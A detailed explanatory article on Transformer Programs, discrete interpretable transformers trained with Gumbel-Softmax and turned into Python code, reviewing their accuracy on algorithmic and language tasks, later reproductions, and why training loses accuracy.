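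The number of terms grows with the network. The best sorting program of Friedman and colleagues has three layers, each with four categorical heads, four numerical heads and four MLPs, and each categorical variable takes one of eight values. Including the inputs, the program has 26 categorical variables and 13 numerical ones, in a stream of $26 \times 8 + 13 = 221$ coordinates, so the score for each answer can have 39 terms. Discrete rules compute all of these terms, but the program still weighs them against each other by comparing real numbers.

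### Training a choice by gradient descent

Even the two-head program has about $2 \times 10^{22}$ possible versions. In the first head, each of the three gates selects one of two variables, and each of the ten rows of the predicate matrix selects one of ten values, which gives $2^3 \times 10^{10}$ versions. The second head can also read the first head's output, so its gates have three variables to select from and it has $3^3 \times 10^{10}$ versions. That is too many programs to try one by one, and gradient descent can't search them directly because it works by small steps and the programs are discrete.

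Friedman and colleagues therefore train probabilities. Every gate and every row of a predicate matrix gets a list of learnable numbers, one for each option, which softmax converts into probabilities. The first head has $3 \times 2 + 10 \times 10 = 106$ of these numbers and the second has $3 \times 3 + 10 \times 10 = 109$. Calling all of them $\Phi$, training minimizes the average loss of a network $\theta$ drawn at random according to these probabilities:

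$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \Phi)}\big[-\log p(y \mid w; \theta)\big],$$

where $w$ is an input and $y$ the correct output. In practice, they draw one network per training step.

Drawing an option at random is itself a hard choice that blocks gradients. Jang, Gu and Poole introduced a way around this in 2017, called Gumbel-Softmax. It builds on an older trick for drawing from a list of options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ One draws a random number $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$ for each option, with $u_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, adds it to $\ln p_i$, and picks the option with the highest sum. Each option then wins with exactly its own probability, as *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics* (2025) sets out. Picking the highest sum still isn't something one can differentiate, so Gumbel-Softmax replaces it with a softmax:

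$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ln p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a hard choice. Suppose a gate has three variables to choose from, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. The sums are −0.31, −0.10 and −2.60, so variable 2 wins this draw even though variable 1 is more probable. These are the weights at different temperatures:

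| Temperature | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 3, the head reads a mixture of all three variables. The gradient then reaches every option and can indicate which would have been more useful. But a program could not contain such a mixture. If a gate gives the token a weight of 0.3 and the position a weight of 0.7, the head at position 7 of the example receives a vector with 0.3 in the coordinate for "a" and 0.7 in the coordinate for position 7. It then applies two rows of its predicate matrix at once, one meant for letters and one for positions. At a temperature of 0.01, the network is practically discrete, but options that aren't drawn get almost no gradient, like the inactive codes in a codebook.

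Training therefore starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. For the in-context learning task and the algorithmic tasks, Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, by the same factor at every step. It reaches 1 after about 48 passes and 0.1 after about 149, so the network spends the last 100 passes close to its final, discrete form. During training, they also replace the hard choice of a position in attention with Gumbel-Softmax. With 16,000 training examples in batches of 512, one run on an algorithmic task takes about 8,000 steps and between five and fifteen minutes on a single graphics card.

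*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that a different program-learning system, which also uses Gumbel-Softmax, did far worse when the temperature fell too quickly and trained reliably when it fell gradually. The paper also notes that the straight-through estimator could replace Gumbel-Softmax, which was chosen mainly because it makes training more stable. With the straight-through estimator, a codebook model makes discrete choices during training but has inexact gradients, whereas Gumbel-Softmax gives exact gradients for a soft model that isn't discrete yet.

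A low temperature makes each draw nearly one-hot, but different draws can still select different options. If a gate ends training with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the head reads one variable in 60% of draws and the other in 40%, even at a temperature of 0.01. The probabilities become lopsided only if one option reliably leads to a lower loss.

### From weights to Python

After training, Friedman and colleagues take the most probable option for every gate and every predicate row, and switch attention from soft to hard. The resulting hard model is deterministic and can be turned into code without further learning. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the hard model always uses the first option.

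Each head becomes a predicate function with one `if` statement per query value, followed by the two lines that select a position and copy from it. Each MLP becomes a function that looks up its inputs in a table. The plain version of this code would be long and full of integers, so the procedure tidies it up in several ways:

- If several query values look for the same key value, they share a branch. In the bracket program, 15 of the 16 positions look for the label 13 in one head, so its predicate needs only two branches.
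- An MLP's most common output becomes the default, and the code lists only the inputs that lead to something else.
- The procedure removes branches that the program can never reach.
- It replaces integers with readable values where it can. Since the first head in the in-context learning program copies tokens, its output must be a token too, and the code can print "a" where the network has a 1 in the seventh coordinate. The outputs of MLPs stay integers.

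The program is laid out this way so that a reader can use an ordinary Python debugger to stop it at any line and look at the value of each variable at each position.

The conversion is deterministic, so the program should behave exactly like the hard model. The hard model can differ a lot from the soft one, though, and may lose some of its accuracy. Lee and colleagues don't assume that the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program give the same answers, so they evaluate each separately.

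### Words as combinations of categories

Friedman and colleagues use one-hot tokens for vocabularies of up to about 100 words. For English text, they keep the 10,000 most common words and replace all others with a single "unknown" token. A one-hot variable for these words would have 10,000 coordinates, so a head that matched words with words would need a predicate matrix with 100 million entries, and no one could read the resulting code.

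Instead, they describe each word by several categorical variables, each with far fewer possible values. Their best program for finding the names of people, places and organizations in news articles uses four variables with 32 values each. The four variables take up 128 coordinates, and each predicate matrix has 1,024 entries. They have $32^4$, or about a million, possible combinations, more than enough to give every word its own. Two variables would have only 1,024 combinations, so many words would have to share one.

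Training decides which value each word gets, starting from GloVe word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together. A reader interprets a value by looking at the words that have it. In the news program, one value of the fourth variable covers Australia, France, Spain and England. Another covers "at" and "In", but also "Saturday" and "match". One head copies this variable from the previous word, and the classifier scores the location label higher when the copied value is the one that includes "at" and "In".

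Some groups are harder to name. Another value of the same variable covers Johnson and Morris but also "Service", and a third includes Toronto, Baltimore and Boston, all in capitals, together with the surname Akram. A head's predicate can refer only to these groups, one variable at a time, and not to a particular word.

Words can also become indistinguishable. In a program that classifies questions by the kind of answer they need, "when" and "date" have the same value in all four variables, so the program treats them as the same word. This is reasonable for this task, since both suggest that the answer is a date. If a task depended on the difference, later layers could not recover it.

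## How accurate Transformer Programs are

On small tasks with few symbols, Transformer Programs are often almost as accurate as ordinary transformers, even though each constraint on them rules out something an ordinary transformer can do. The gap grows as inputs get longer. When an answer has several tokens, the usual scoring method makes it easy to overlook how many answers are wrong.

### Seven small tasks

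Friedman and colleagues took seven tasks from the paper that introduced RASP. In that paper, Weiss and colleagues trained four ordinary transformers on each task, in the sizes their RASP programs called for. On most tasks, the best of the four reached at least 99.5% accuracy.

For each task, Friedman and colleagues sampled 20,000 inputs, trained on 16,000 of them and set aside 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They tried networks with two or three layers, four or eight heads per layer and two or four MLPs per layer, with five random starting points. They then picked the model with the best validation accuracy and reported its token accuracy on the test set:

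| Task | Required output | Example | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The input backwards | abbc → cbba | 99.79% |
| Histogram | How often each token occurs | abbc → 1221 | 100.00% |
| Double histogram | How many different tokens occur as often as this one | abbc → 2112 | 98.40% |
| Sorting | The input in order | cbab → abbc | 99.83% |
| Frequency ranking | Each different token once, most frequent first, with ties in order of appearance | abbc → bac | 75.69% |
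| Brackets, one type | Whether the string so far is balanced (T), could still become balanced (P) or is invalid (F) |()) → PTPTF | 99.30% |
| Brackets, two types | The same | ({})(} → PPPTPF | 99.09% |

Five of the seven programs exceed 99% accuracy, but the tasks are tiny. Inputs have at most 16 tokens in the bracket tasks and 8 in the others, including the markers for the start and end of the sequence. In the standard settings that Lee and colleagues describe, a sorting input has at most six values, drawn from five symbols. That allows only 19,530 different inputs, slightly fewer than the 20,000 distinct ones that Friedman and colleagues say they sampled. If they used the same settings, their training set contained about four fifths of all possible sorting inputs. The two histogram tasks and frequency ranking test generalization better, because each allows 335,922 inputs and training covers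 less than 5% of them.

A high score is also easier to get on some tasks than on others. Once a bracket string becomes invalid, it stays invalid, so in a random string of 15 brackets of one type, about 70% of the correct labels are F (invalid). A program that always answers F would score about 70% on such strings. Friedman and colleagues generated about half of their bracket inputs at random.

The counting heads matter a good deal for some tasks. When Friedman and colleagues trained programs with only categorical variables, accuracy fell to 83.20% on the histogram task, 55.89% on double histogram and 64.13% on frequency ranking, but stayed above 99% on the other four tasks. The high accuracy on brackets is a little surprising, since the natural way to check them is to count how many are still open.

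Later reruns agree with most of the 2023 figures. In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published network sizes and then searched a wider range. On frequency ranking, they got 82.39% with the published sizes and 83.14% with larger networks, both well above the original 75.69%. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) got 76.44% when they reran the method as a baseline for their own version.

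The scores for double histogram differ far more. Oosterlaar and colleagues reached 99.67% with the published sizes, but Lai-Dang and colleagues reached only 66.78%. Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues got 64.11% in a student project at TU Delft, published in *Reproduction Blog*. They suspect that the original experiment used settings missing from the paper. Luck may also explain the gap, because Oosterlaar and colleagues kept the best of five runs, and results on this task vary widely between runs. In Lee and colleagues' study, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% depending on the random starting point.

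### Ordinary transformers and longer inputs

Friedman and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on these tasks, with a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a similar search over layers and heads. The ordinary transformers did better on all but the two histogram tasks, probably because Transformer Programs have counting built in, while ordinary transformers have to learn it.

They then raised the maximum sequence length from 8 to 16 tokens, and after that also raised the vocabulary size from 8 to 16. Both kinds of network usually lost some accuracy with longer sequences and more with the larger vocabulary, but the Transformer Programs lost much more. In the hardest setting, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points.

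Friedman and colleagues show these results only as a chart. Sochirca and colleagues ran the same three settings on five of the tasks and give the numbers for Transformer Programs:

| Task | Vocabulary 8, length 8 | Vocabulary 8, length 16 | Vocabulary 16, length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.74% | 62.84% | 42.06% |
| Histogram | 99.95% | 99.92% | 99.93% |
| Double histogram | 64.11% | 81.74% | 71.30% |
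| Sorting | 99.98% | 99.12% | 88.09% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.07% | 74.75% | 53.76% |

These figures may somewhat understate how accurate the programs can be, because Sochirca and colleagues kept the network sizes that had worked best on the small versions, whereas Friedman and colleagues searched again for each setting. Still, reversal loses 37 points when only the length doubles. This failure is odd, since a short RASP program can reverse a sequence of any length. Friedman and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to the training procedure. Histogram is unaffected because the rule of counting the tokens equal to the current one is the same at every length. Double histogram improves with longer inputs and then gets worse again, which looks more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of difficulty.

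All these networks were trained and tested on inputs of the same maximum length. Oosterlaar and colleagues also trained programs on sequences of up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 tokens and tested them on sequences up to ten tokens longer, or twice as long for brackets. On the histogram task, the programs did about as well on the longer inputs as on the training data. On most other tasks, accuracy on longer inputs was well below training accuracy, though programs trained on a wider range of lengths did better. Reversal was again the worst task, because the longer training sequences were already too hard.

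A likely reason for the difference is that a histogram program only needs to compare tokens, while a sorting or reversal program has to use positions. Each position has its own coordinate and its own row in a predicate matrix, so the network can't learn what to do at a position that never occurs in training.

### Names in news articles

Friedman and colleagues also tried two kinds of task with real English text. The first is named entity recognition, which means finding and labelling the names in news articles. They used the CoNLL-2003 dataset, which has 14,041 training sentences, but left out the longest ones. These programs use only categorical heads and MLPs. They measured accuracy after fixing every choice, so the scores are for the hard model.

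Most words in a news article are not names, so a model can label most words correctly while missing many names. Researchers therefore use precision $P$, the share of the model's marked names that are right, and recall $R$, the share of the actual names that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
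| Ordinary transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The word-frequency baseline gives each word the label it most often has in the training data, without looking at its neighbours. The Transformer Program beats this baseline by 9.9 points. The program's precision is slightly lower, but it finds many more of the names, so it must be using context. It also beats the ordinary transformer by 5.6 points. Lai-Dang and colleagues found a larger gap in their rerun, where the Transformer Program scored 75.8 and the ordinary transformer scored 66.6.

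This comparison gives little evidence of how a Transformer Program would fare against a strong language model. The ordinary transformer here has at most three layers and learns the task from the same 14,041 sentences or fewer. Its only other knowledge of English comes from the GloVe word vectors it starts with, which don't depend on context. Friedman and colleagues didn't test a pretrained language model, which would already have learned from far more text how words are used in sentences.

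Both networks also receive an "unknown" token in place of any word outside the 10,000 most common, which makes names much harder to find because many of them are rare. A model that reads pieces of words could use the spelling of an unfamiliar surname, but these two can use only the surrounding words.

The ordinary transformer seems to have been a weak baseline, since it beat a plain list of words and labels by only 4.3 points. In Lai-Dang and colleagues' rerun, it scored about the same as that list. With so little training data, the constraints may even help the Transformer Program, because a network with fewer options is less able to memorize accidental patterns.

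### Classifying questions, reviews and news

The second kind of language task was to classify short texts. Here the baseline is a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. These are the accuracies on four standard datasets:

| Dataset | Bag of words | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions, six types) | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
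| MR (film reviews, positive or negative) | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subj (sentences, objective or subjective) | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| AG News (news, four topics) | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

On the reviews and the subjectivity task, the three models score within 0.7 points of each other, so a score near 78% or 93% doesn't show that a model has learned more than which words go with which class. Networks gain much from using more than individual words only on question classification, where the ordinary transformer does best.

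Even that lead is uncertain. When Lai-Dang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the Transformer Program scored higher on all four datasets, with 84.2% to the ordinary transformer's 83.4% on the questions. The ordinary transformer's score on the questions was 5.2 points lower than in the first paper, a drop larger than its original lead. The two seem about equally good at these tasks when both are small and have the same limited data.

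### Whole answers

Most of the algorithmic tasks require several output tokens, and an answer is useful only if all of them are right. Friedman and colleagues followed the earlier RASP paper in reporting token accuracy, which doesn't measure how often a program solves the whole problem. Lee and colleagues measured this directly in a larger study published in October 2026.

They used the seven original tasks and two addition tasks that Oosterlaar and colleagues introduced. They also adopted the wider range of network sizes from that reproduction, with one to four layers, and two to 16 heads and two to eight MLPs per layer. For each of the nine tasks, they trained all 48 resulting configurations from five random starting points, for a total of 2,160 models. Inputs were still short, with at most eight tokens except in brackets and addition with hints.

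Token accuracy and sequence accuracy can differ widely on addition problems. For 47 + 35, the input has six tokens, counting the start marker and the plus sign, so the network produces six outputs. The scoring ignores the first. The next two should be 8 and 2, and the last three should be filler tokens because the answer is shorter than the input. If the program answers 72 and fills the last three positions correctly, four of the five scored positions are right. Its token accuracy on this problem is then 80%, but its sequence accuracy is zero because one digit is wrong.

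For each task, Lee and colleagues report one selected model:

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0 |
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0 |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 0.17 |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 0.96 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 1.29 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 3.60 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 51.86 |
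| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 66.44 |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 72.39 |

The selected program for addition solves about one in 37 of its test problems, though three quarters of its output tokens are correct. This is strikingly bad because both numbers have one or two digits, so there are only 12,100 possible problems even if 7 and 07 count as different.

The gap between token accuracy and sequence accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed. Dividing the share of wrong tokens by the share of wrong sequences gives a rough estimate of the fraction of positions that are wrong in an incorrect sequence. For addition, 24.88% of tokens and 97.27% of sequences are wrong, so an incorrect sum has errors in about a quarter of its scored positions. That is roughly one error per problem, and usually no more than two. For frequency ranking, the fraction is about a fifth.

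In double histogram, the same calculation gives about 60%, so the errors are concentrated in a few inputs. All tokens that occur equally often need the same answer, so a program that gets it wrong tends to be wrong at several positions at once. That is why double histogram has higher sequence accuracy than the two-type bracket task despite slightly lower token accuracy.

Filler tokens also inflate the token scores for addition and frequency ranking. In the 47 + 35 example, they make up three of the five scored positions, so a program could score 60% without getting any digit right. In frequency ranking, an input of seven tokens with three different values has a three-token answer followed by four fillers.

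In addition with hints, a letter precedes each digit. The problem 9 + 99 becomes a9+a9b9, and the answer 108 becomes a1b0c8. The letters in the answer also count towards the score, and they are easy to predict because they always run a, b, c. Scoring them probably explains some of the rise in token accuracy from 75.12% to 91.52%, but it can't explain the rise in sequence accuracy, because an answer counts there only if its digits are right too. Sequence accuracy improves even though the letters don't line up digits of the same place value. In a9+a9b9, the first number's units have the letter a and the second number's units have b.

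### Comparing the 2026 and 2023 results

Lee and colleagues' table reports their best runs, so one should not expect the same accuracy from training a Transformer Program once. On the weaker tasks, accuracy varies a lot between starting points. Over five runs of addition with hints, sequence accuracy (the share of whole answers that are correct) ranged from 24.0% to 39.7%. Three of the five runs of addition without hints solved no test problems. On frequency ranking, sequence accuracy ranged from 6.7% to 19.1%, but the table gives 16.45% because Lee and colleagues selected the model by its token accuracy.

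The addition scores aren't comparable with earlier ones because the training data changed. Before training, Lee and colleagues corrected two errors in the code they inherited: it treated a whole answer as a single token, and it restricted the second number to one digit, although the task was supposed to allow two. Oosterlaar and colleagues had been surprised to find that larger networks did better at addition without hints than with them. In the corrected version, larger networks do much better with hints.

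Token accuracy on the original seven tasks is easier to compare, and it generally matches or exceeds the 2023 results. Accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 75.69% to 82.89%, but the larger networks may not be the cause, since two reproductions scored above 82% with the published sizes. Scoring conventions complicate the comparison here too, because including filler tokens can give a different score from counting only the answer.

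It is unclear how far Transformer Programs are behind ordinary transformers in sequence accuracy, because Lee and colleagues did not train any ordinary transformers. The 2023 comparison used token accuracy, and a small gap in token accuracy could be a large gap in the share of whole answers that are correct. Both studies also estimate accuracy from samples, which can miss errors. Even the histogram program with a perfect test score gave a wrong answer to an input within its training range.

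## Where the accuracy of Transformer Programs is lost

A Transformer Program can fail at a task because its parts are too limited to express a correct program in a network of the given size, or because training doesn't find a correct program that exists. A more flexible kind of attention head could solve the first problem without helping with the second. Friedman and colleagues think training is the main problem, because they can write a correct Transformer Program by hand for many of the tasks where their method fails.

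### Starting close to the answer

Their case study is reversal. A correct program, adapted from Weiss and colleagues, needs only two layers with one head each. The first head copies the position of the end marker to every position, which gives the length. An MLP subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. For the input "abc", the variables are:

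| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | b | c | end |
| First head (length) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MLP (length minus position) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second head (output) | end | c | b | a | start |

The same rule works at every length, but training doesn't seem to find it. Even on short inputs, the best learned program for reversal has three layers with eight heads each.

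To find out which part is hard to learn, Friedman and colleagues trained the small two-layer network on inputs of up to 16 tokens with a vocabulary of 16. They started some parts at their correct values and the others at random. Training could still change every part, and the inner weights of the MLP and the classifier always started at random. These are the token accuracies of the resulting programs in three runs each:

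| Parts that started at random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gates and predicates | 23.2% | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| None of the gates and predicates | 99.9% | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| MLP's gates | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| First head's predicate | 99.1% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| First head's gates | 35.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
| Second head's predicate | 37.9% | 40.3% | 18.5% |
| Second head's gates | 17.1% | 13.7% | 20.2% |

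The second row shows that this network can express an almost perfect program. It also learns the subtraction by itself. But when either head's gates start at random, accuracy stays below 45%.

This is surprising because the gates have so few settings. The first head reads its query, key and value each from one of two variables, the token or the position, so there are only eight combinations, few enough to try them all. A likely explanation is that the other parts don't stay correct. While a head reads the wrong variables, the correct settings elsewhere don't lower the loss, and training may change them before the head learns to read the right ones.

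Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one component of either attention layer starts at random. Their results support this less clearly for the first head's predicate. When it started at random, one run reached 99.1%, and the three runs averaged 87.1%, not far below the 93.5% average with every gate and predicate set correctly. Three runs are too few to distinguish these averages.

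### Averages that disappear

Even when training reaches high accuracy, the final program may be less accurate. Gumbel-Softmax lets a gate output a mixture of variables during training, and later parts of the network can come to depend on that mixture.

Suppose variable A holds the digit 4, variable B holds the digit 3, and an MLP has to output their sum. If a gate gives each variable a weight of 0.5, the MLP receives a vector with 0.5 in the coordinates for 3 and 4. The order of the digits doesn't matter in addition, so this one vector is enough to work out the sum. Fixing the gate to variable A removes the second digit:

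| A | B | Sum | Mixture | Gate fixed to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.5 at 3, 0.5 at 4 | 1 at 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 0.5 at 4, 0.5 at 8 | 1 at 4 |

The MLP now receives the same vector in both rows, so it gives the same output for both, and at least one output is wrong. In training, the weights vary between random draws, but the MLP can still identify both digits whenever both coordinates are clearly above zero.

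A discrete MLP can also add two digits if one of its two gates selects A and the other selects B. But as long as the mixture works, the loss does little to make the gates specialize.

Lee and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy in an addition network with four layers, each with 24 heads and eight MLPs. They trained it for 500 passes through the data. After 71 passes, the soft model had a sequence accuracy of 90.50%, but the program they extracted at that point got all the answer digits right on only 14.16% of 5,000 test problems.

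The first percentage counts an answer as correct only if its digits and the filler tokens after it are all correct, while the second checks only the digits. The second rule is easier to satisfy, so the difference in scoring can't explain the drop. If the run used the standard schedule, the temperature at that point was still about 1.3, so many of the choices could have been far from discrete.

Lowering the temperature gradually does less damage than fixing every choice at once, because the rest of the network can adapt. With gradual lowering, the same run ended at 56.12% instead of 14.16%, still 34 points below its peak. A high peak doesn't guarantee a good final program. The best final score in this group of runs, 69.60%, came from a different starting point that didn't have the highest peak.

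The results on double histogram are even more erratic. Lee and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random starting points, on data with a wider spread of counts than usual. All five soft models exceeded 99.89% sequence accuracy at some point in training. The final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%. If one run in five succeeds, training five networks gives about a two in three chance of at least one perfect program.

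Lee and colleagues attribute these losses to the change in what later computations receive, but they don't report which mixtures the networks depended on. Other causes are possible. For example, a network may receive too little gradient to correct a bad choice once the temperature is low.

They also tried entropy regularization, an extra term in the loss that depends on how undecided the choices are. On addition, average token accuracy rose from 91.61% to 93.03%. Two weak runs improved, but the strongest got worse. The new runs also used more data and twice as many passes, so it's unclear how much the extra term contributed.

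### What a correct program costs

The case for blaming training depends on correct programs that people can write by hand, so it matters how large those programs are. Lee and colleagues built one for each of seven tasks. Here $V$ is the number of different symbols in the input and $n$ the number of digits in each number to be added:

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 1 |
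| Reversal | 2 | 1 |
| Sorting | 3 | $V$ |
| Frequency ranking | 2 | $2V$ |
| Brackets, one type | 6 | 3 |
| Brackets, two types | 6 | 5 |
| Addition | $n + 2$ | 1 |

Addition needs many layers because of carries. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to 8 or less stops any carry from the right. If the sum is exactly 9, the column passes on any carry it receives. In 999 + 001, the carry from the last column changes every other digit. The hand-written program uses $n$ layers to pass carries and two more to prepare the columns and compute the final digits, so it needs four layers for two-digit numbers and 12 for ten-digit numbers.

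Frequency ranking needs only two layers but a huge lookup table. No single head can directly test whether one position comes before another, so the hand-written program collects the count and first position of every symbol and looks up the answer in a table covering every case. The table grows roughly as $N^V$, where $N$ is the sequence length and $V$ is the number of symbols. That is $8^6 = 262{,}144$ entries for a length of 8 and 6 symbols, and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for a length of 16 and 16 symbols.

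Lee and colleagues don't claim that these programs are the smallest possible, and smaller ones probably exist. Fast adders in computer chips combine neighbouring columns in pairs, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of digits. A Transformer Program might be able to do the same, since combining the carry behaviour of two columns needs only a nine-entry table.

A ranking program could also compare symbols two at a time. Each comparison involves two counts and two first positions, which have $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible combinations. Six symbols form 15 pairs, so the comparisons would need about 61,000 entries in total, and further steps would have to turn the results into a ranking.

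A lack of layers doesn't seem to be the main problem in two-digit addition. The hand-written program has no more layers than the deepest networks that Lee and colleagues trained, yet their selected baseline solved only 2.73% of the test problems. The comparison isn't exact, because the hand-written program needs both numbers padded to the same number of digits.

The bracket programs have six layers, two more than the deepest network in the main experiment. Lee and colleagues also trained six-layer networks, which had room for the known solution, but training didn't find it. With one bracket type, the best of five runs reached 97.55% sequence accuracy, lower than the best shallower network's 98.60%. With two types, the best result rose only from 95.75% to 96.50%, and the worst run scored 81.90%.

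The limit on frequency ranking is harder to identify. The hand-written table reads the counts and first positions of every symbol at once, whereas an MLP in the standard design reads only two variables. The hand-written program therefore doesn't prove that a network of the size used in training could express a correct solution, so both explanations remain possible for this task. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that their restricted components may be less expressive than those of standard transformers, and cite theoretical results showing that hard attention is less expressive.

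### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Their Adaptive Transformer Programs, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, change the training scheme and both kinds of attention head.

The new training scheme gradually replaces softmax with sparsemax, a function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax finds the list of non-negative weights adding up to one that lies closest to the scores. Once one option leads all the others by at least 1, it gets the entire weight:

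| Scores of three options | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.52, 0.39, 0.09 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 |
| 1.5, 0.2, −1.0 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 1, 0, 0 |

A choice can therefore become fully discrete while training is still going on, which should leave less to lose at the end. At temperature $\tau$, the network uses the blend

$$y = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\,y_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2},$$

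so $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. Both functions still receive random noise, as in Gumbel-Softmax.

The new categorical head computes two attention patterns. One comes from the usual predicate, and the other gives every query–key pair a real-valued score. A small network sets a weight $g$ between 0 and 1, and the head uses

$$A = g\,A_{\text{predicate}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}.$$

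The small network's only input is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicate's pattern and a reference pattern. Lai-Dang and colleagues treat this divergence as a measure of uncertainty and intend the head to rely more on the scores when uncertainty is high.

During training, the reference pattern moves from uniform towards a one-hot version of the predicate's own pattern. By the end, the two should be almost identical, so their divergence should be close to zero everywhere. The head would then use nearly the same mixture for every input, and the gate could no longer respond to uncertainty.

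The new numerical head adds positional information to the numbers it sums, so that equal counts at different positions can be told apart. The head is more flexible because its outputs are no longer limited to integers, but converting MLPs to tables relied on that limit.

It is also unclear how the mixed attention becomes code. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe the extraction process as essentially unchanged, and their printed example heads contain only ordinary predicates. If the scores still affect the network after training, a program made of predicates alone would give different answers than the network. The paper doesn't report match accuracy, which would settle the question.

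In their experiments, token accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81% on double histogram and from 76.44% to 80.80% on frequency ranking. On the other tasks, where the original method already scored about 98% or more, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. By their count, the programs were also shorter.

The two large gains look less impressive because the original method scored higher than the adaptive version on both tasks in other studies. The adaptive version may have corrected a problem in one set of baseline runs without improving on what the original method can do.

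The results on longer reversals are more promising. With up to 16 tokens, the adaptive version reached 83.11%, 20 points more than Sochirca and colleagues got from the original method. With a vocabulary of 16 as well, it reached 59.35%, 17 points more than they got. On sorting in the harder setting, however, its 87.6% was no better than their result. It was also no better on most of the language tasks, scoring 0.7 points lower on finding names in news articles and lower on three of the four classification datasets.

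Lai-Dang and colleagues also tested the three changes separately on frequency ranking:

| Changes to the original method | Token accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.44% |
| Training scheme only | 73.61% |
| Categorical heads only | 77.34% |
| Numerical heads only | 76.26% |
| Both kinds of head | 78.62% |
| All three | 80.80% |

The training scheme lowers accuracy when used alone but raises it when both new heads are present. This interaction may be real, but the choice of starting points could also explain differences of two or three percentage points.

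In 2026, Lee and colleagues tested these changes on frequency ranking with a larger network. Over five starting points, their adaptive version averaged 64.98% token accuracy, compared with 81.78% for the original method. Its best run scored 68.91%, below the original method's worst run of 80.90%.

This is strong evidence that the changes don't reliably help, but it doesn't prove that the 2025 results were wrong. Lee and colleagues wrote their own implementation, and the first paper is inconsistent about an important detail. Its appendix sets $\alpha$ to 1 at high temperatures and 0 at low ones, the reverse of the main text, so someone who followed the appendix would use sparsemax at the start of training and softmax at the end.

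### Building in more counts

A simpler approach is to give the network useful numbers at the start, so it doesn't have to learn to compute them. In *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, Menon and Beloglazov test two such additions.

The first, prefix-sum counts, records how often each symbol has occurred before the current position. For the input 2 0 2 2, the running count of 2s is 0, 1, 1, 2. A single head in the bidirectional networks used for these tasks can't compute this because it can't select all earlier positions.

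The second is a module that calculates five numbers at each position: the length of the input, the count of the current symbol, its relative frequency, whether it is the most common symbol and whether it occurs only once. A learned gate then selects among the five. These are token accuracies in the hardest setting, with a length and vocabulary of 16:

| Task | Original method | Prefix-sum counts | Counting module | Both |
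|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 50.89% | 98.14% | 54.41% | 65.64% |
| Histogram | 99.94% | 100.00% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Reversal | 41.83% | 44.28% | 38.03% | 39.39% |
| Sorting | 79.70% | 81.12% | 84.71% | 79.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 54.05% | 57.13% | 50.49% | 53.79% |

Menon and Beloglazov say they measure exact matches of whole sequences, but their scores seem more likely to be token accuracies. On short inputs, their unmodified networks score 72.95% on frequency ranking, which is close to the token accuracies in other studies and far above the sequence accuracy of Lee and colleagues' best baseline.

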